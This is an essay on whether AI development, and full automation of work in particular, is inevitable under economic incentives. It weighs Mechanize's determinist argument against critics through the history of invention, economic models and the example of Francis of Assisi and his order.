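# Is AI development bound to follow economic incentives, or can people choose otherwise?

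## What does it mean to call a technology inevitable?

To call an artificial intelligence (AI) technology inevitable is to claim that someone will build it whatever people now choose. If that is true, laws, boycotts and resignations can change little. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), of Mechanize, a company working on the automation of jobs, made a strong version of the claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They argued that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the future course of civilization, at least to a first approximation. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a blogger named Keller replied that people do not always follow their incentives, citing Francis of Assisi, the medieval saint who gave all he had to the poor. Whether that example bears on the future of the AI industry depends on what is meant by "inevitable", a word people use for several claims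 of very different strength.

The technologies in dispute are mostly hypothetical. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or surpass people across a wide range of tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) would far exceed them. Barnett and colleagues write about full automation, in which AI systems and robots would replace people in virtually all jobs.

### Four claims under one word

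Someone who calls a technology inevitable may mean any of these:

- Somebody will build it some day.
- Somebody will build it within a stated number of years.
- Humanity will develop it in roughly the same order and the same form, whatever happens along the way.
- No choice can do more than delay it.

The claim that a technology will arrive some day is the easiest to defend. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "Technological Completion Conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that even if nobody funds the direct route to a capability, an indirect route may turn up, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture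 could still be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach even after indefinite effort, or people might be able to develop it and never do so.

Bostrom accepts that funding can bring one capability forward and leave another for later. He also considers his view compatible with a re-run of history in which the Industrial Revolution came at a very different time and place, or never came and invention continued at a slow trickle. Nor does his view require people to use every capability they obtain. His conjecture applies only if research continues, so a civilization that gave up research altogether would not be a counterexample. One can accept all of this and still think that AI could develop in very different ways over the next fifty years.

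Barnett and colleagues make the much stronger claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever people choose now, and that attempts to block a technology only delay it.

Human cloning shows how much these claims differ. Barnett and colleagues admit that it looks like a genuine counterexample, since nobody has developed it in the generation or so since it became feasible, but they answer that a generation is too short a test. If somebody clones a person in 2300, it will have been true all along that cloning would arrive some day, but anyone who predicted it within twenty-five years of its becoming feasible will have been wrong. Technologies that became feasible much later than cloning, such as large language models, will also have come into use centuries before it, so the order of arrival will not have matched the order of feasibility.

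The birth of a human clone in 2300 would not show that people's choices could only have delayed cloning. If each generation had renewed a ban until legislators narrowly repealed it that year, a few different votes would have kept it in place, and nothing in this example means the ban had to end eventually. Those legislators would also decide whether there were three clones or three million, so their choices would affect more than timing.

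### Inevitable by when?

In the blog post *On Inevitability* (August 2026), Borretti objects that the word "inevitable" on its own covers the entire future of humanity, and that almost anything will happen on that timescale. Human extinction is inevitable too, if only because of thermodynamics. A speaker can therefore get agreement that humans will probably not be the dominant intelligence in a million years, and then conclude that people might as well build superintelligence now. Borretti compares this to arguing that someone who will die some day may as well die today.

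His repair is to attach a number. A technology is "n-inevitable" if it is inevitable within n years, so that somebody might claim, for example, that AGI is 5-inevitable and ASI 10-inevitable. A little notation makes the idea exact. Take a group of people, and let A be the set of choices open to them. For each choice a in A, let T(a) be the number of years until somebody builds the technology if the group makes that choice, with T(a) infinite if nobody ever builds it. Let c be the choice that the group in fact makes. Then:

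- The technology arrives some day: T(c) is finite.
- The technology is n-inevitable: T(a) ≤ n for every a in A.
- Choices can only delay the technology: T(a) is finite for every a in A.

The claim that choices can only delay a technology does not specify how long the delay could last. A ban that held for four hundred years would be consistent with it, and a delay that long would matter a good deal to everyone who lived during it. The claim that a delay would be short needs a separate argument, though people tend to imagine a short one when they hear that a law would "only delay" AI.

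When a technology arrives, historians learn the value of T(c) under the choices people made, but not what it would have been under other choices. A long list of inventions that did appear is therefore weak evidence that nobody could have stopped them. Cases in which people tried to stop a technology are more useful.

Inevitability also depends on whose choices are included in A. A technology may well be 5-inevitable for a single engineer, because a colleague will take over the work, but that does not make it 5-inevitable for all the large companies acting together, or for the governments of the United States and China. People who argue from "if we don't, someone else will" to "humanity has no choice" have switched from one group's choices to everyone's.

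Borretti thinks the claims that put a date on AGI and ASI are false, mainly because so few people can advance the technology. By his count, there are in effect two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly. They share methods, and the same small set of researchers moves between them. He says nuclear proliferation would once have seemed much more inevitable, since Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted the bomb and even North Korea managed to build one.

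This partly supports his argument. If only a few companies can do the work, a few decisions would be enough to stop it, which wouldn't be true of a technology that any workshop could develop. But needing only a few people to agree doesn't mean they are likely to, and a company that stops may leave room for a competitor slightly behind it. His count also seems low, since he describes researchers moving between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

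A deadline also makes it possible to prove a prediction wrong. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, also missed. In 2005 he fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72%, though he offered the figure only as notional. Adoption in the United States is now about 92%. Both predictions could be proved wrong because they included a date or a number, but nobody can disprove a prediction that something will happen eventually.

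Fisher and Severini also separate writers who think it certain that AI will transform society from writers who think it likely. To justify certainty, one would have to establish beyond doubt that non-biological intelligence is possible, that people could recognise it, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Most people who think about the question would settle for "likely". But how likely an outcome is doesn't determine whether people can choose otherwise. Tonight's dinner is nearly certain, even though it is entirely up to the cook. An outcome can also be uncertain when no spectator can influence it, as with the roll of a fair die. A 90% forecast of AGI by some date is partly a forecast of what people will decide, so it isn't evidence that they could not decide otherwise.

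### Do machines make history?

The dispute over AI is a recent case of an older one about technological determinism, a family of views that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Karl Marx gave the standard example when he wrote that the hand-mill brings a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill a society of industrial capitalists. Today the term "technological determinism" is mostly a criticism. Smith (1994), in the essay collection *Does Technology Drive History?*, reports that historians who closely study the origins of technologies generally regard them as social products, open to democratic control.

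The definition combines two theses, and a person can hold one without the other. The first is that technology shapes society. Keller accepts this and even claims the label "technodeterminist", arguing that rice and wheat produce different societies because rice needs irrigation controlled by a large group, while wheat suits the family farm. The second is that technology develops under its own momentum, whatever society wants. Only this second thesis, called autonomy, bears directly on inevitability, because a village can be shaped by its crop and still have chosen which crop to plant.

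*Do Machines Make History?* (1967), by the economist Robert Heilbroner, examined both theses and restarted the debate among historians of technology. On autonomy, Heilbroner argued that productive technology follows a roughly fixed sequence, so that a society cannot reach the steam-mill without passing through the hand-mill, or nuclear power without electricity. He offered three pieces of evidence: independent inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time; technology makes few leaps, and nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500; and scientists can say something sensible about what will be technically possible decades ahead. He attributed the sequence to limits on the stock of knowledge and on material competence, meaning what the workshops and industries of an age can make. Hero of Alexandria described a steam engine in antiquity, but nobody could build a useful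 one until people could cast large iron cylinders accurately, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton still had trouble fitting the piston.

Heilbroner said he had shown this to be plausible, not proved it. His argument is also only about the order in which technologies must appear. The steam-mill cannot come before the hand-mill, but a society with hand-mills may never go on to steam. Heilbroner restricted his sequence to societies interested in developing such technology, and he noted that many have not been. Social conditions also affect where technology gets applied. Interchangeable parts appeared first in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. They succeeded in America, where the government supported them and labour was expensive.

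He recommended applying what William James had called "soft determinism" to the thesis that technology shapes society. The steam-mill requires factory workers who keep to a strict timetable, and that requirement is hard to escape. But the steam-mill does not determine who owns the factory. The Soviet Union, for example, ran an industrial economy without capitalists.

Much of the disagreement between determinists and their opponents, often called constructivists, comes from studying technology at different scales. Constructivists trace each technology to the decisions and conflicts of particular groups. A historian who follows one laboratory for five years will find arguments over money and design that could have gone either way. Someone who compares whole civilizations over a thousand years will find that most of those details made little difference, and determinism will look much stronger.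 Both can be right. Heilbroner himself claimed that technology developed in parallel across cultures only in its broad outlines, not in its inner detail. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller. It may be very hard to say where she will be one hour into her journey, but easy to say that she will have arrived after five.

A pattern established over millennia cannot be applied to a decision about next year. Most proposals for holding back AI concern a few companies over years or decades, and determinism has the least support at that scale.

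Heilbroner concluded that technological determinism is the problem of one historical epoch, a point that advocates of inevitability rarely address. In this epoch, markets and science have unleashed technical change while the means of public control are still rudimentary. On this view, technology's influence on society can vary, and better institutions would reduce it.

### Determinism and fatalism

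Determinism in general is the view that choices, like everything else, have causes, while fatalism is the view that choices make no difference to the outcome. People often confuse the two, which is partly why the claim that a technology is inevitable seems persuasive.

Ancient philosophers discussed a fallacy known as the idle argument. If it is fated that a sick man will recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. This is a mistake, because calling the doctor may be what makes him recover. Even if the causes of his call went back to before he was born, the call could still be what saved him. In the notation used earlier, a determinist claims that earlier events caused c, the choice people in fact make. A fatalist claims that T(a) is the same for every a, which neither implies the determinist's claim nor follows from it.

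If money causes most of what AI executives decide, their decisions are predictable, and people can rely less on their conscience. But a government could also change those decisions by changing what is profitable, with a tax or a liability rule. So determinism about incentives explains how a policy could work. Fatalism also requires that whenever one person or country stops, another does the same work just as soon. That is an empirical claim about competition, and it may be true in some industries and false in others.

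Even Barnett and colleagues think people can affect the timing, since they end their essay by inviting engineers to help speed things up. People who believe that AGI is coming regardless also have a strong reason to get there first, so Fisher and Severini argue that if it does become inevitable, this will be in large part because enough powerful competitors believed it was. That belief would then be one of the causes of the outcome, and people can revise it.

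### Incentives, renunciation and restraint

Here, a material incentive is a prospect of money, power or competitive advantage, and moral and religious motives do not count. If they did, the statement that people follow their incentives would be true by definition. One could say that Francis of Assisi wanted holiness more than wealth, and so followed his incentive like everyone else. That may be a reasonable way to talk about motivation, but it is useless for prediction, because it fits equally well whether a man keeps his fortune or gives it away. The inevitability claim needs incentives that an observer can identify before people act on them.

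Renunciation is one person's deliberate choice to refuse or give up a material gain. Restraint is a decision by a company, a profession, a state or a group of states to hold back a technology that would have been profitable. Either can occur without the other. An engineer who resigns and gives up her shares has renounced a gain, but her employer may still ship the product on schedule. A parliament can ban a profitable product without any of its members giving up any money. A company that drops a product because nobody would buy it has not shown restraint, so a claim of restraint needs some evidence that the technology would have been profitable.

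## Why do some argue that AI must follow its strongest economic incentive?

In their essay of 6 October 2025, Barnett and colleagues reject a choice that many people think the AI industry has, between building tools that help workers and building agents that replace them. They say that somebody will build the agents anyway, because agents will be far more useful. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

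1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, and nature fixes those dependencies.
2. Once the prerequisites for a useful technology exist, somebody soon invents it. If one inventor gives up, another gets there.
3. Few solutions to a given problem work well, so societies with the same problem end up with similar technologies.
4. When a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage and has no close substitute, attempts to prevent it fail.
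5. AI systems that do whole jobs without people will offer such an advantage.
6. Therefore somebody will build AI that can do virtually every job, and people can affect only how soon.

The argument doesn't require everyone to want money. Suppose nine companies in ten refuse on principle to replace their staff. The tenth replaces them, sells more cheaply and takes the others' customers. Through this kind of selection, competition shrinks or removes companies that forgo gains, whatever their motives. Barnett and colleagues expect companies that don't recognise the trend to struggle or to change course under pressure. A saintly chief executive therefore doesn't refute the argument on her own, and this is a serious problem for Keller's reply, which uses the example of Francis of Assisi.

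The three founders have a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the essay ends with a job advertisement for engineers at Mechanize. *You Better Mechanize* quotes their launch announcement, which describes a startup that makes simulated work environments, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". Besiroglu previously co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, and Fortune reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called him a traitor for moving to Mechanize.

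None of this refutes the argument, since a company can profit from a claim that is true. Luke Drago is no more neutral, because his company, Workshop Labs, builds AI meant to keep people in work. In *Technocalvinism*, he says that people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not need to do anything to bring it about. But Barnett and colleagues claim only that the outcome is inevitable, not its timing, so they can consistently hire people to reach it sooner.

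### The order of inventions

Nobody could have made a telescope before people learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues infer from cases like this that people discover the "tech tree", the branching sequence of technologies, rather than design it. Technologies do depend on earlier ones. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, writing in Asterisk, describes a database he built of more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, with over 1,700 links between them. The links form a directed acyclic graph, meaning that they run from earlier inventions to later ones and never loop back.

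But dependencies of this kind leave a great deal open. If ten technologies all depend on one earlier invention and not on each other, people can invent them in 10 × 9 × … × 1, or about 3.6 million, different orders. Drago points out that nothing in principle requires tools for attacking computers to come before tools for defending them. Fortier-Dubois says that nobody can use his tree to predict the next big technology. The tree also includes only technologies that people did invent, so it doesn't show how many others they could have invented.

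Some of the links between inventions look accidental. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the revolving mechanism of the Colt revolver for a camera to photograph the transit of Venus. His device inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", which probably inspired the movie camera that Thomas Edison and William Dickson invented in 1891. A determinist can answer that without revolvers somebody would have found another way to film things. That seems right, but it supports only the claim that film would arrive, not the stronger claim about the order and form in which inventions arrive.

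### What simultaneous invention proves

Barnett and colleagues put more weight on simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran his jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the patent office for almost identical telephones. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth.

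Sociologists have collected cases of independent invention for a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The list includes calculus, oxygen and natural selection, and they credit four men with discovering sunspots in 1611. They concluded that inventions do not depend on any single inventor and are inevitable if the preconditions are in place.

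The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). He proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries made independently by more than one person, so a discovery made only once is what needs explaining. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts.

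It is hard to know how much a count of 148 multiples proves, because there is no clear total to compare it with. Once an invention is widely known, few people have a reason to invent it again, so a determinist can argue that others would have made any one-off invention independently if it had not been published. That may often be correct, but it means that no number of one-off inventions could count against the theory, and a long list of multiples shows only that they are common.

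Many of the cases are also less simultaneous than they sound. Ogburn and Thomas include the achromatic lens, with dates of 1729 and 1758, and a theorem in geometry, with dates of 1733 and 1840. They list Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity under 1865 and then, with three other names, under 1900. Each gap is a rough estimate of how much longer the world would have waited for a discovery or invention without the first person to make it. The estimate is a few hours for the telephone and thirty-five years for the laws of heredity.

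Merton himself stated a more important limit on this evidence. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that multiples suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton on how common multiples are, but the prerequisites they then discuss are technical, such as computing power. They say little about what happens when few people are investigating a problem.

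For example, suppose twenty teams are working on a problem, and each has a 10% chance of solving it in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds in a year is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so the average wait is a little under fourteen months. If one team quits, the average wait grows by about a week. If eighteen quit, it grows to more than five years, and if all twenty quit, the problem is never solved. The case of Bell and Gray is comparable to one team quitting. It shows that one inventor is replaceable while many others are trying, but it gives almost no evidence of what would happen if most of them stopped.

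Determinists would naturally answer that valuable problems attract people's attention, and often they do. The hourglass may be an exception. The ancient Egyptians had water clocks at least 3,500 years ago and glass-blowing is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass that Asterisk reports is an Italian painting from 1338. Unless earlier hourglasses have been lost, people had what they needed to make one for about thirteen centuries before anyone did.

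Barnett and colleagues also give an example from AI, where the gap was much shorter. Using the revenue of the chip company Nvidia, they infer that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But OpenAI was already looking for ways to use that much computing power, so this example, too, measures only how long the wait is when people are trying hard.

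Drago argues that Google could have made more money by not publishing its paper on the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He adds that OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return, and that most of its staff did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. He concludes that such choices brought general intelligence decades closer. I doubt that anyone can know this, since another laboratory might have done the same things a year or two later, just as Gray would have introduced the telephone if Bell had not. Still, if Drago is right about the motives, people started the current AI boom partly by ignoring the most obvious financial incentive, which counts against the theory that incentives determine the course of AI.

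### Aztecs, Spaniards and the wheel

Isolated societies that kept developing the same technologies would be better evidence, because they could not have copied one another. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilization that had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the two had in common: irrigated and terraced farming, cities on rectangular grids, the concept of zero, currency, monumental stone buildings, hereditary nobles, tax officials and standing armies. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately but work in much the same way. They explain such similarities by arguing that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

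They also list the wheel among the technologies that distant civilizations developed independently, but it is Drago's best counterexample. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one over sixty miles long, but had no carts.

The usual explanation for the lack of wheeled transport in Mesoamerica is that the region had no suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow or handcart, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry packs. A determinist can fairly say that a wheelbarrow saves much less labour than an ox-cart, so the wheel was worth less there. That is plausible, but it makes the outcome depend on local circumstances as well as on the state of knowledge.

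The Spanish brought the cart to Mesoamerica, and its arrival is evidence that useful technologies spread. A determinist can also point out that Mexico City is full of cars today, but nobody knows what an isolated Mesoamerica would have done in another thousand years. Drago notes that a prediction without a deadline is impossible to refute, and the wait for a technology can be very long. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and by his account nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

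There are also fewer independent cases of convergence than the number of literate societies suggests. According to Asterisk, people invented writing separately only three or four times, and every other literate society got it from another. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed their own states. So societies tend to converge, sometimes strikingly, but there are many exceptions.

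### Which societies count as evidence?

A determinist might dismiss the exceptions by arguing that they come from premodern societies that were never developing toward modern technology. Maas examines this argument in *No True Scotland*, part of a series on technological history and the future of AI. He considers five ways of deciding which societies were properly "technological" and finds none of them satisfactory.

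One way to identify a civilization is to look for features such as stone monuments, roads and a standing army. Maas objects that if certain technologies define a civilization, it is circular to conclude that all civilizations converged on them. The comparison of Aztecs and Spaniards risks this circularity, since several of their similarities are features of this kind. This test also leaves out people who managed large projects without such features. For example, Neolithic Britons living at subsistence level built Silbury Hill, a mound similar in age and volume to the pyramids of Giza.

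Judging societies by the art they left behind favours those that built in stone. The Kushans, for example, built wooden towers hundreds of feet high at Peshawar, which burned down after lightning strikes. Judging societies by how well they treated their people would exclude oppressive states with important technologies, and judging them by how long they lasted would underrate the many empires that fell to less advanced neighbours.

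Determinists can best defend their view with the remaining test, which is whether a society helped bring about the Industrial Revolution. Heilbroner later wrote that an "economic force field" guides technical change under capitalism, which makes its path much easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. If he is right, the Aztecs' lack of carts doesn't count against determinism, because they had no such force field.

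Maas replies that premodern economies changed considerably, and that historians still disagree about which earlier developments made industry possible: cheap coal, dense populations, printing, a culture of improvement or something else. He would therefore count premodern cases on both sides of the argument, judging each case individually.

Heilbroner's distinction still seems partly right, since a modern company has rivals and investors that a Maya road-builder did not. But anyone who dismisses the Aztecs' lack of carts as a counterexample must also give up their tax officials and street grids as supporting evidence. That leaves about two and a half centuries of industrial history in countries that traded with and copied one another, which is closer to one trial than to many.

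### When one decision matters

Another objection is that a few people at a few moments determine what happens for decades. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the air defence forces, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. Had he followed protocol, there might have been a nuclear war. If history contains enough moments like this, small differences accumulate, and two worlds that begin almost alike can end up with very different technologies.

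The determinist's best answer is the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers on the same day in February 1876. If Bell had fallen ill that month, telephones would have developed much as they did, which suggests that small differences in the history of invention tend not to matter in the long run. Determinists can also respond to the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of an American missile attack to be false in 1983. His decision was about using nuclear weapons, which both superpowers had built long before.

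That answer works well for ordinary inventions, but it doesn't show that humanity will develop the same technologies whatever people choose now. A nuclear war would be a choice, and it would change what anybody could build for a long time, so a determinist has to add "unless civilization collapses". How much a decision about AI matters depends largely on whether it resembles Bell's case or Petrov's. Bell had a rival with an almost identical design, while nobody else was in a position to correct Petrov's decision if he got it wrong.

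### From tools to full automation

Even if history showed that valuable technologies always get developed, Barnett and colleagues would need to explain why replacing workers is worth more than helping them. They use the example of cleaning a room. An employer can give a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm, but she still has to be in the room. A humanoid robot could do the whole job, and a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any people.

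One can put this as a comparison of costs. Suppose a cleaner earns *w* an hour, her tools cost *a* an hour, and with them she cleans *m* rooms an hour. A robot costs *r* an hour and cleans *q* rooms. The employer saves money by using the robot when

*r*/*q* < (*w* + *a*)/*m*.

Better tools raise *m*, so the cleaner can stay competitive for a long time. But she has to live on *w*, which limits how far it can fall, and she can only be in one room at a time, which limits *m*. Robots have no cost of living, and manufacturers can keep making them cheaper and faster until energy and materials limit them. If progress continues, the robot should eventually outcompete her. This is a good argument, and it applies to any job in which the customer cares only about the result. Barnett has acknowledged that people might still prefer humans for some work, perhaps childcare.

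It includes no date, however. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will mainly assist workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited, and according to *You Better Mechanize*, the founders expect AGI to be relatively far off. The law and the market could change a great deal before the inequality holds for most jobs.

Drago thinks tools could stay competitive for much longer than Mechanize expects. Products often get cheaper as companies make more of them, as solar panels did, and there are more individual customers for tools than large companies wanting to automate. Toolmakers could therefore get feedback faster and improve their products sooner. He also hopes for powerful systems confined to narrow fields, like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins.

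But Drago concedes that tools may not stay cheaper at every task. He also worries that the market for them will shrink once many people have lost their incomes, so he wants developers to start now. Any lead tools have because agents are unreliable will shrink as agents improve. Drago makes a reasonable case that people could build a different kind of AI economy for a while, but he doesn't show that competition would preserve it.

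Barnett and colleagues extend the argument from companies to countries. They expect advanced AI to make economies grow so quickly that any nation without it falls far behind. Compound growth supports this view. As an illustration, if two economies start out the same size, and one grows by 3% a year and the other by 20%, the second is about 4.6 times as large as the first after ten years. A gap of that size would put any government under pressure.

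Even so, countries sometimes accept disadvantages, and they could accept falling behind. A country can also adopt a technology later without helping to invent it. Most importantly, the comparison between one nation that abstains and others that go ahead leaves out the case where the main developers all hold back together.

Voters have incentives too. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed there was about a 1 in 3 chance of wages crashing below subsistence level within twenty years, and a 2 in 3 chance within a hundred. If people came to believe that, most would have a strong material incentive to stop full automation, and in a democracy they could vote accordingly.

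Barnett and colleagues could reply in two ways. First, a country that obeyed such voters would lose ground to one that did not, though this again assumes that some other country goes ahead. Second, Mechanize has argued elsewhere that redistribution would spread the new wealth widely enough for most people to live far better than they do today. If so, voters would have less to fear. But they would have to trust that the redistribution would last, and Barnett has warned that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

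## What does Francis of Assisi's renunciation of wealth prove?

Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller points out that plenty of water is far above the sea, in clouds, lakes and glaciers. People do not always take the path of least resistance either. Francis of Assisi lived in a feudal society in which the rich did as they liked, but he gave the poor everything he had.

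Keller has two other examples. The Amish, a Christian community that avoids much modern technology, still exist despite pressure to modernise. Thailand still has a king, whom it is illegal to insult, long after democracy became the normal form of government in rich countries. Keller uses these cases mainly to argue that a society can hold out against its incentives "for a little while". He expects water to run downhill eventually, but some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years.

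The comparison with water helps the other side too. About 97% of the world's water is in the oceans, and the rest is above them because the sun's heat lifted it there. Exceptions to the downhill flow need a source of energy, so anyone who hopes that people will hold AI back has to identify what would motivate them and how long that motivation would last.

### How much Keller concedes

Keller accepts a good deal of technological determinism. Besides the rice and wheat example, Keller argues that farming with ploughs produced more patriarchal societies than farming with hoes, because physical strength matters little in hoe farming. A country with abundant natural resources tends to get a government that cares more about controlling those resources than about treating people well.

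Some of this evidence is weaker than Keller suggests. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Water Above the Ocean* looked up a study of rice and wheat farmers and found that it measured individualism by asking people to draw circles for themselves and their friends, then comparing the circles' sizes. The commenter thought psychologists must have better tests.

Determinism is also why Keller worries about AI. If governments no longer depend on their citizens' work, citizens will have to rely on their rulers' kindness or on whatever power they still have, and Keller considers both unreliable.

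Even so, Keller does not want the United States to stop AI progress on its own, thinks the odds of a good future are decent, and counts the deaths that delaying self-driving cars would cause. The essay grants that people can influence the course of AI development but cannot stop it. Keller objects that Barnett and colleagues treat the way AI will arrive as settled, even though Britain's former colonies reached independence by very different routes. Keller also objects that they write as though people who speed AI up bear no responsibility for it.

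So Keller doesn't need Francis to show that people can prevent full automation. He only has to show that human beings are not water.

### What one exception can refute

Consider two generalisations:

- Everyone always follows material incentives.
- Outcomes follow material incentives on the whole.

If Francis gave up his wealth for nothing material in return, the claim that everyone follows economic incentives is false, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every person. His example doesn't refute the claim that people generally follow them, just as one tall woman doesn't refute the claim that men are taller than women on average. Refuting the general claim would take many exceptions, or a few among the people whose decisions determine outcomes.

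Barnett and colleagues call economic incentives "unavoidable". If they mean that nobody can disregard a chance of gain, Francis proves them wrong. But their argument from competition requires only that some people pursue a gain that others refuse, as other merchants would go on selling cloth if Francis gave his away. They also allow for exceptions like him, since they say that the future is fixed "to a first approximation" and that humanity will develop "roughly" the same technologies.

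This defence makes the claim hard to test, because Barnett and colleagues do not specify how many exceptions an approximation can have and still hold. If critics point to a profitable technology that people held back for thirty years, a determinist can call it a local deviation, like Francis, and do the same with the next one. To judge whether a generalisation holds "on the whole", somebody has to count the cases for and against it.

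Exceptions also differ in how much they matter. *Human agency at stake*, a contribution to the same debate on LessWrong, argues that if history follows a power law, in which a few events or people account for most of the effect, some people's acts matter far more than others'. A handful of refusals could then change the outcome even if almost everyone else followed economic incentives. Francis had unusual influence, since thousands of men copied him, but they did so by choice. He had no means of making a banker give up his bank. The combined effect of refusals depends on who refuses and who can replace them.

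### What counts as an incentive?

If "incentives" means material gain, the claim that people always follow their incentives is false of Francis and presumably of others. A determinist could count holiness among his incentives, but if anything a person wants counts as an incentive, the claim is true by definition and can't predict whether an executive will automate a million jobs for profit or refuse out of conscience.

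Economists have a more careful version of the broad reading, called revealed preference, which goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s. They ignore what people say about their motives and watch what they choose. If a man picks *x* when he could have had *y*, he reveals that he prefers *x*. If his preferences are consistent and stable, he won't pick *y* on another day when *x* is also available. A man who gave away a fortune on Monday and accepted it back on Tuesday, in the same circumstances, would fail this test.

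As far as anyone can tell, Francis passes this test. Robson (2006), in *The Franciscans in the Middle Ages*, dates his conversion to 1206, and Francis was still committed to poverty when he died twenty years later. On this approach, he was perfectly rational but had unusual tastes.

A small model shows what this answer costs the determinist. Suppose Francis has wealth *W*. He keeps an amount *m* and gives away *g*, so that *m* + *g* = *W*. Suppose also that he acts as if he were maximising

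*m* + *kg*,

where *k* is the value he puts on a coin given away, compared with a coin he keeps. If *k* is less than 1, he keeps everything. If *k* is greater than 1, he gives everything away. An economist who saw the gift would conclude that his *k* was above 1.

Francis valued being poor, and didn't simply want the poor to have more. The Rule he wrote for his followers forbade them to accept coins at all, directly or through anyone else. Either motive could explain his original gift, but they lead to opposite predictions about what he would do next. If the economist assumes he only wanted the poor to have more, she might wrongly predict that he would accept any well-paid job so as to have more to give. She can repair her model by adding a term for poverty, but only after seeing more of his behaviour.

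Preferences can also change. In *The Testament of St. Francis*, which he dictated just before his death, Francis recalled that the sight of lepers had once been bitter to him. After he went among them and helped them, what had been bitter became sweet, and shortly afterwards he left secular life. An economist who had estimated his preferences from his earlier choices would have been badly wrong about how he would later live.

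Revealed preference is still a useful theory for people whose past choices are known and whose values hold steady, which may include most executives most of the time. But using it to forecast AI development requires forecasting the values of the people who will decide. Much of the appeal of the inevitability argument was that financial incentives were supposedly enough to predict what would happen, without examining anyone's values.

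The determinist's best option is to retreat to the modest claim that more people will do something if the material reward for it goes up. Francis's example doesn't contradict this claim, and it yields predictions, such as that more engineers will apply to automate jobs if the pay doubles. But it gives only the direction of a change, not its size. Whether enough people will agree to build the technology depends on how many would turn down the money, which experiments can help measure, and how many people are needed to build it.

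### The order that Francis left behind

Francis's renunciation faced a harder test once other people had to live by it. His first companions gave all they had to the poor, and each made do with one patched tunic, a cord and trousers. They worked with their hands, and when employers withheld their wages, they begged from door to door. The Rule that the pope approved in 1223 required friars to own nothing.

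Robson reports that Francis's friars reached almost every diocese of Christendom and had more than 1,400 friaries within a century of his death. By about 1300, according to the Medieval Sourcebook, most of the leading scholars at the major universities and most inquisitors were Franciscans or members of the Dominicans, another order of friars founded in the same period. Men doing this work need libraries, churches and somewhere to live.

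Francis seems to have recognized the danger. In his Testament he ordered the friars not to add explanations to the Rule, and not to ask the papal court for letters that would secure them a church or protect their preaching. Four years after he died, the order's leaders asked the pope whether they had to obey the Testament.

In *Quo elongati* (1230), Pope Gregory IX told the friars that they did not have to obey Francis's Testament. Gregory had been a friend of Francis and claimed to know his intentions well, but he ruled that Francis could not bind the whole order without the consent of its ministers, or bind a successor who was his equal. Gregory confirmed that the friars could own nothing, individually or together, but could use books, equipment and other movable goods. If they needed to buy something, they could present an agent to a donor. The friars chose this agent, but he counted as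 acting for whoever was paying or receiving the money. For other needs, the agent could deposit money with a "spiritual friend" of the friars, who would spend it as the friars saw fit.

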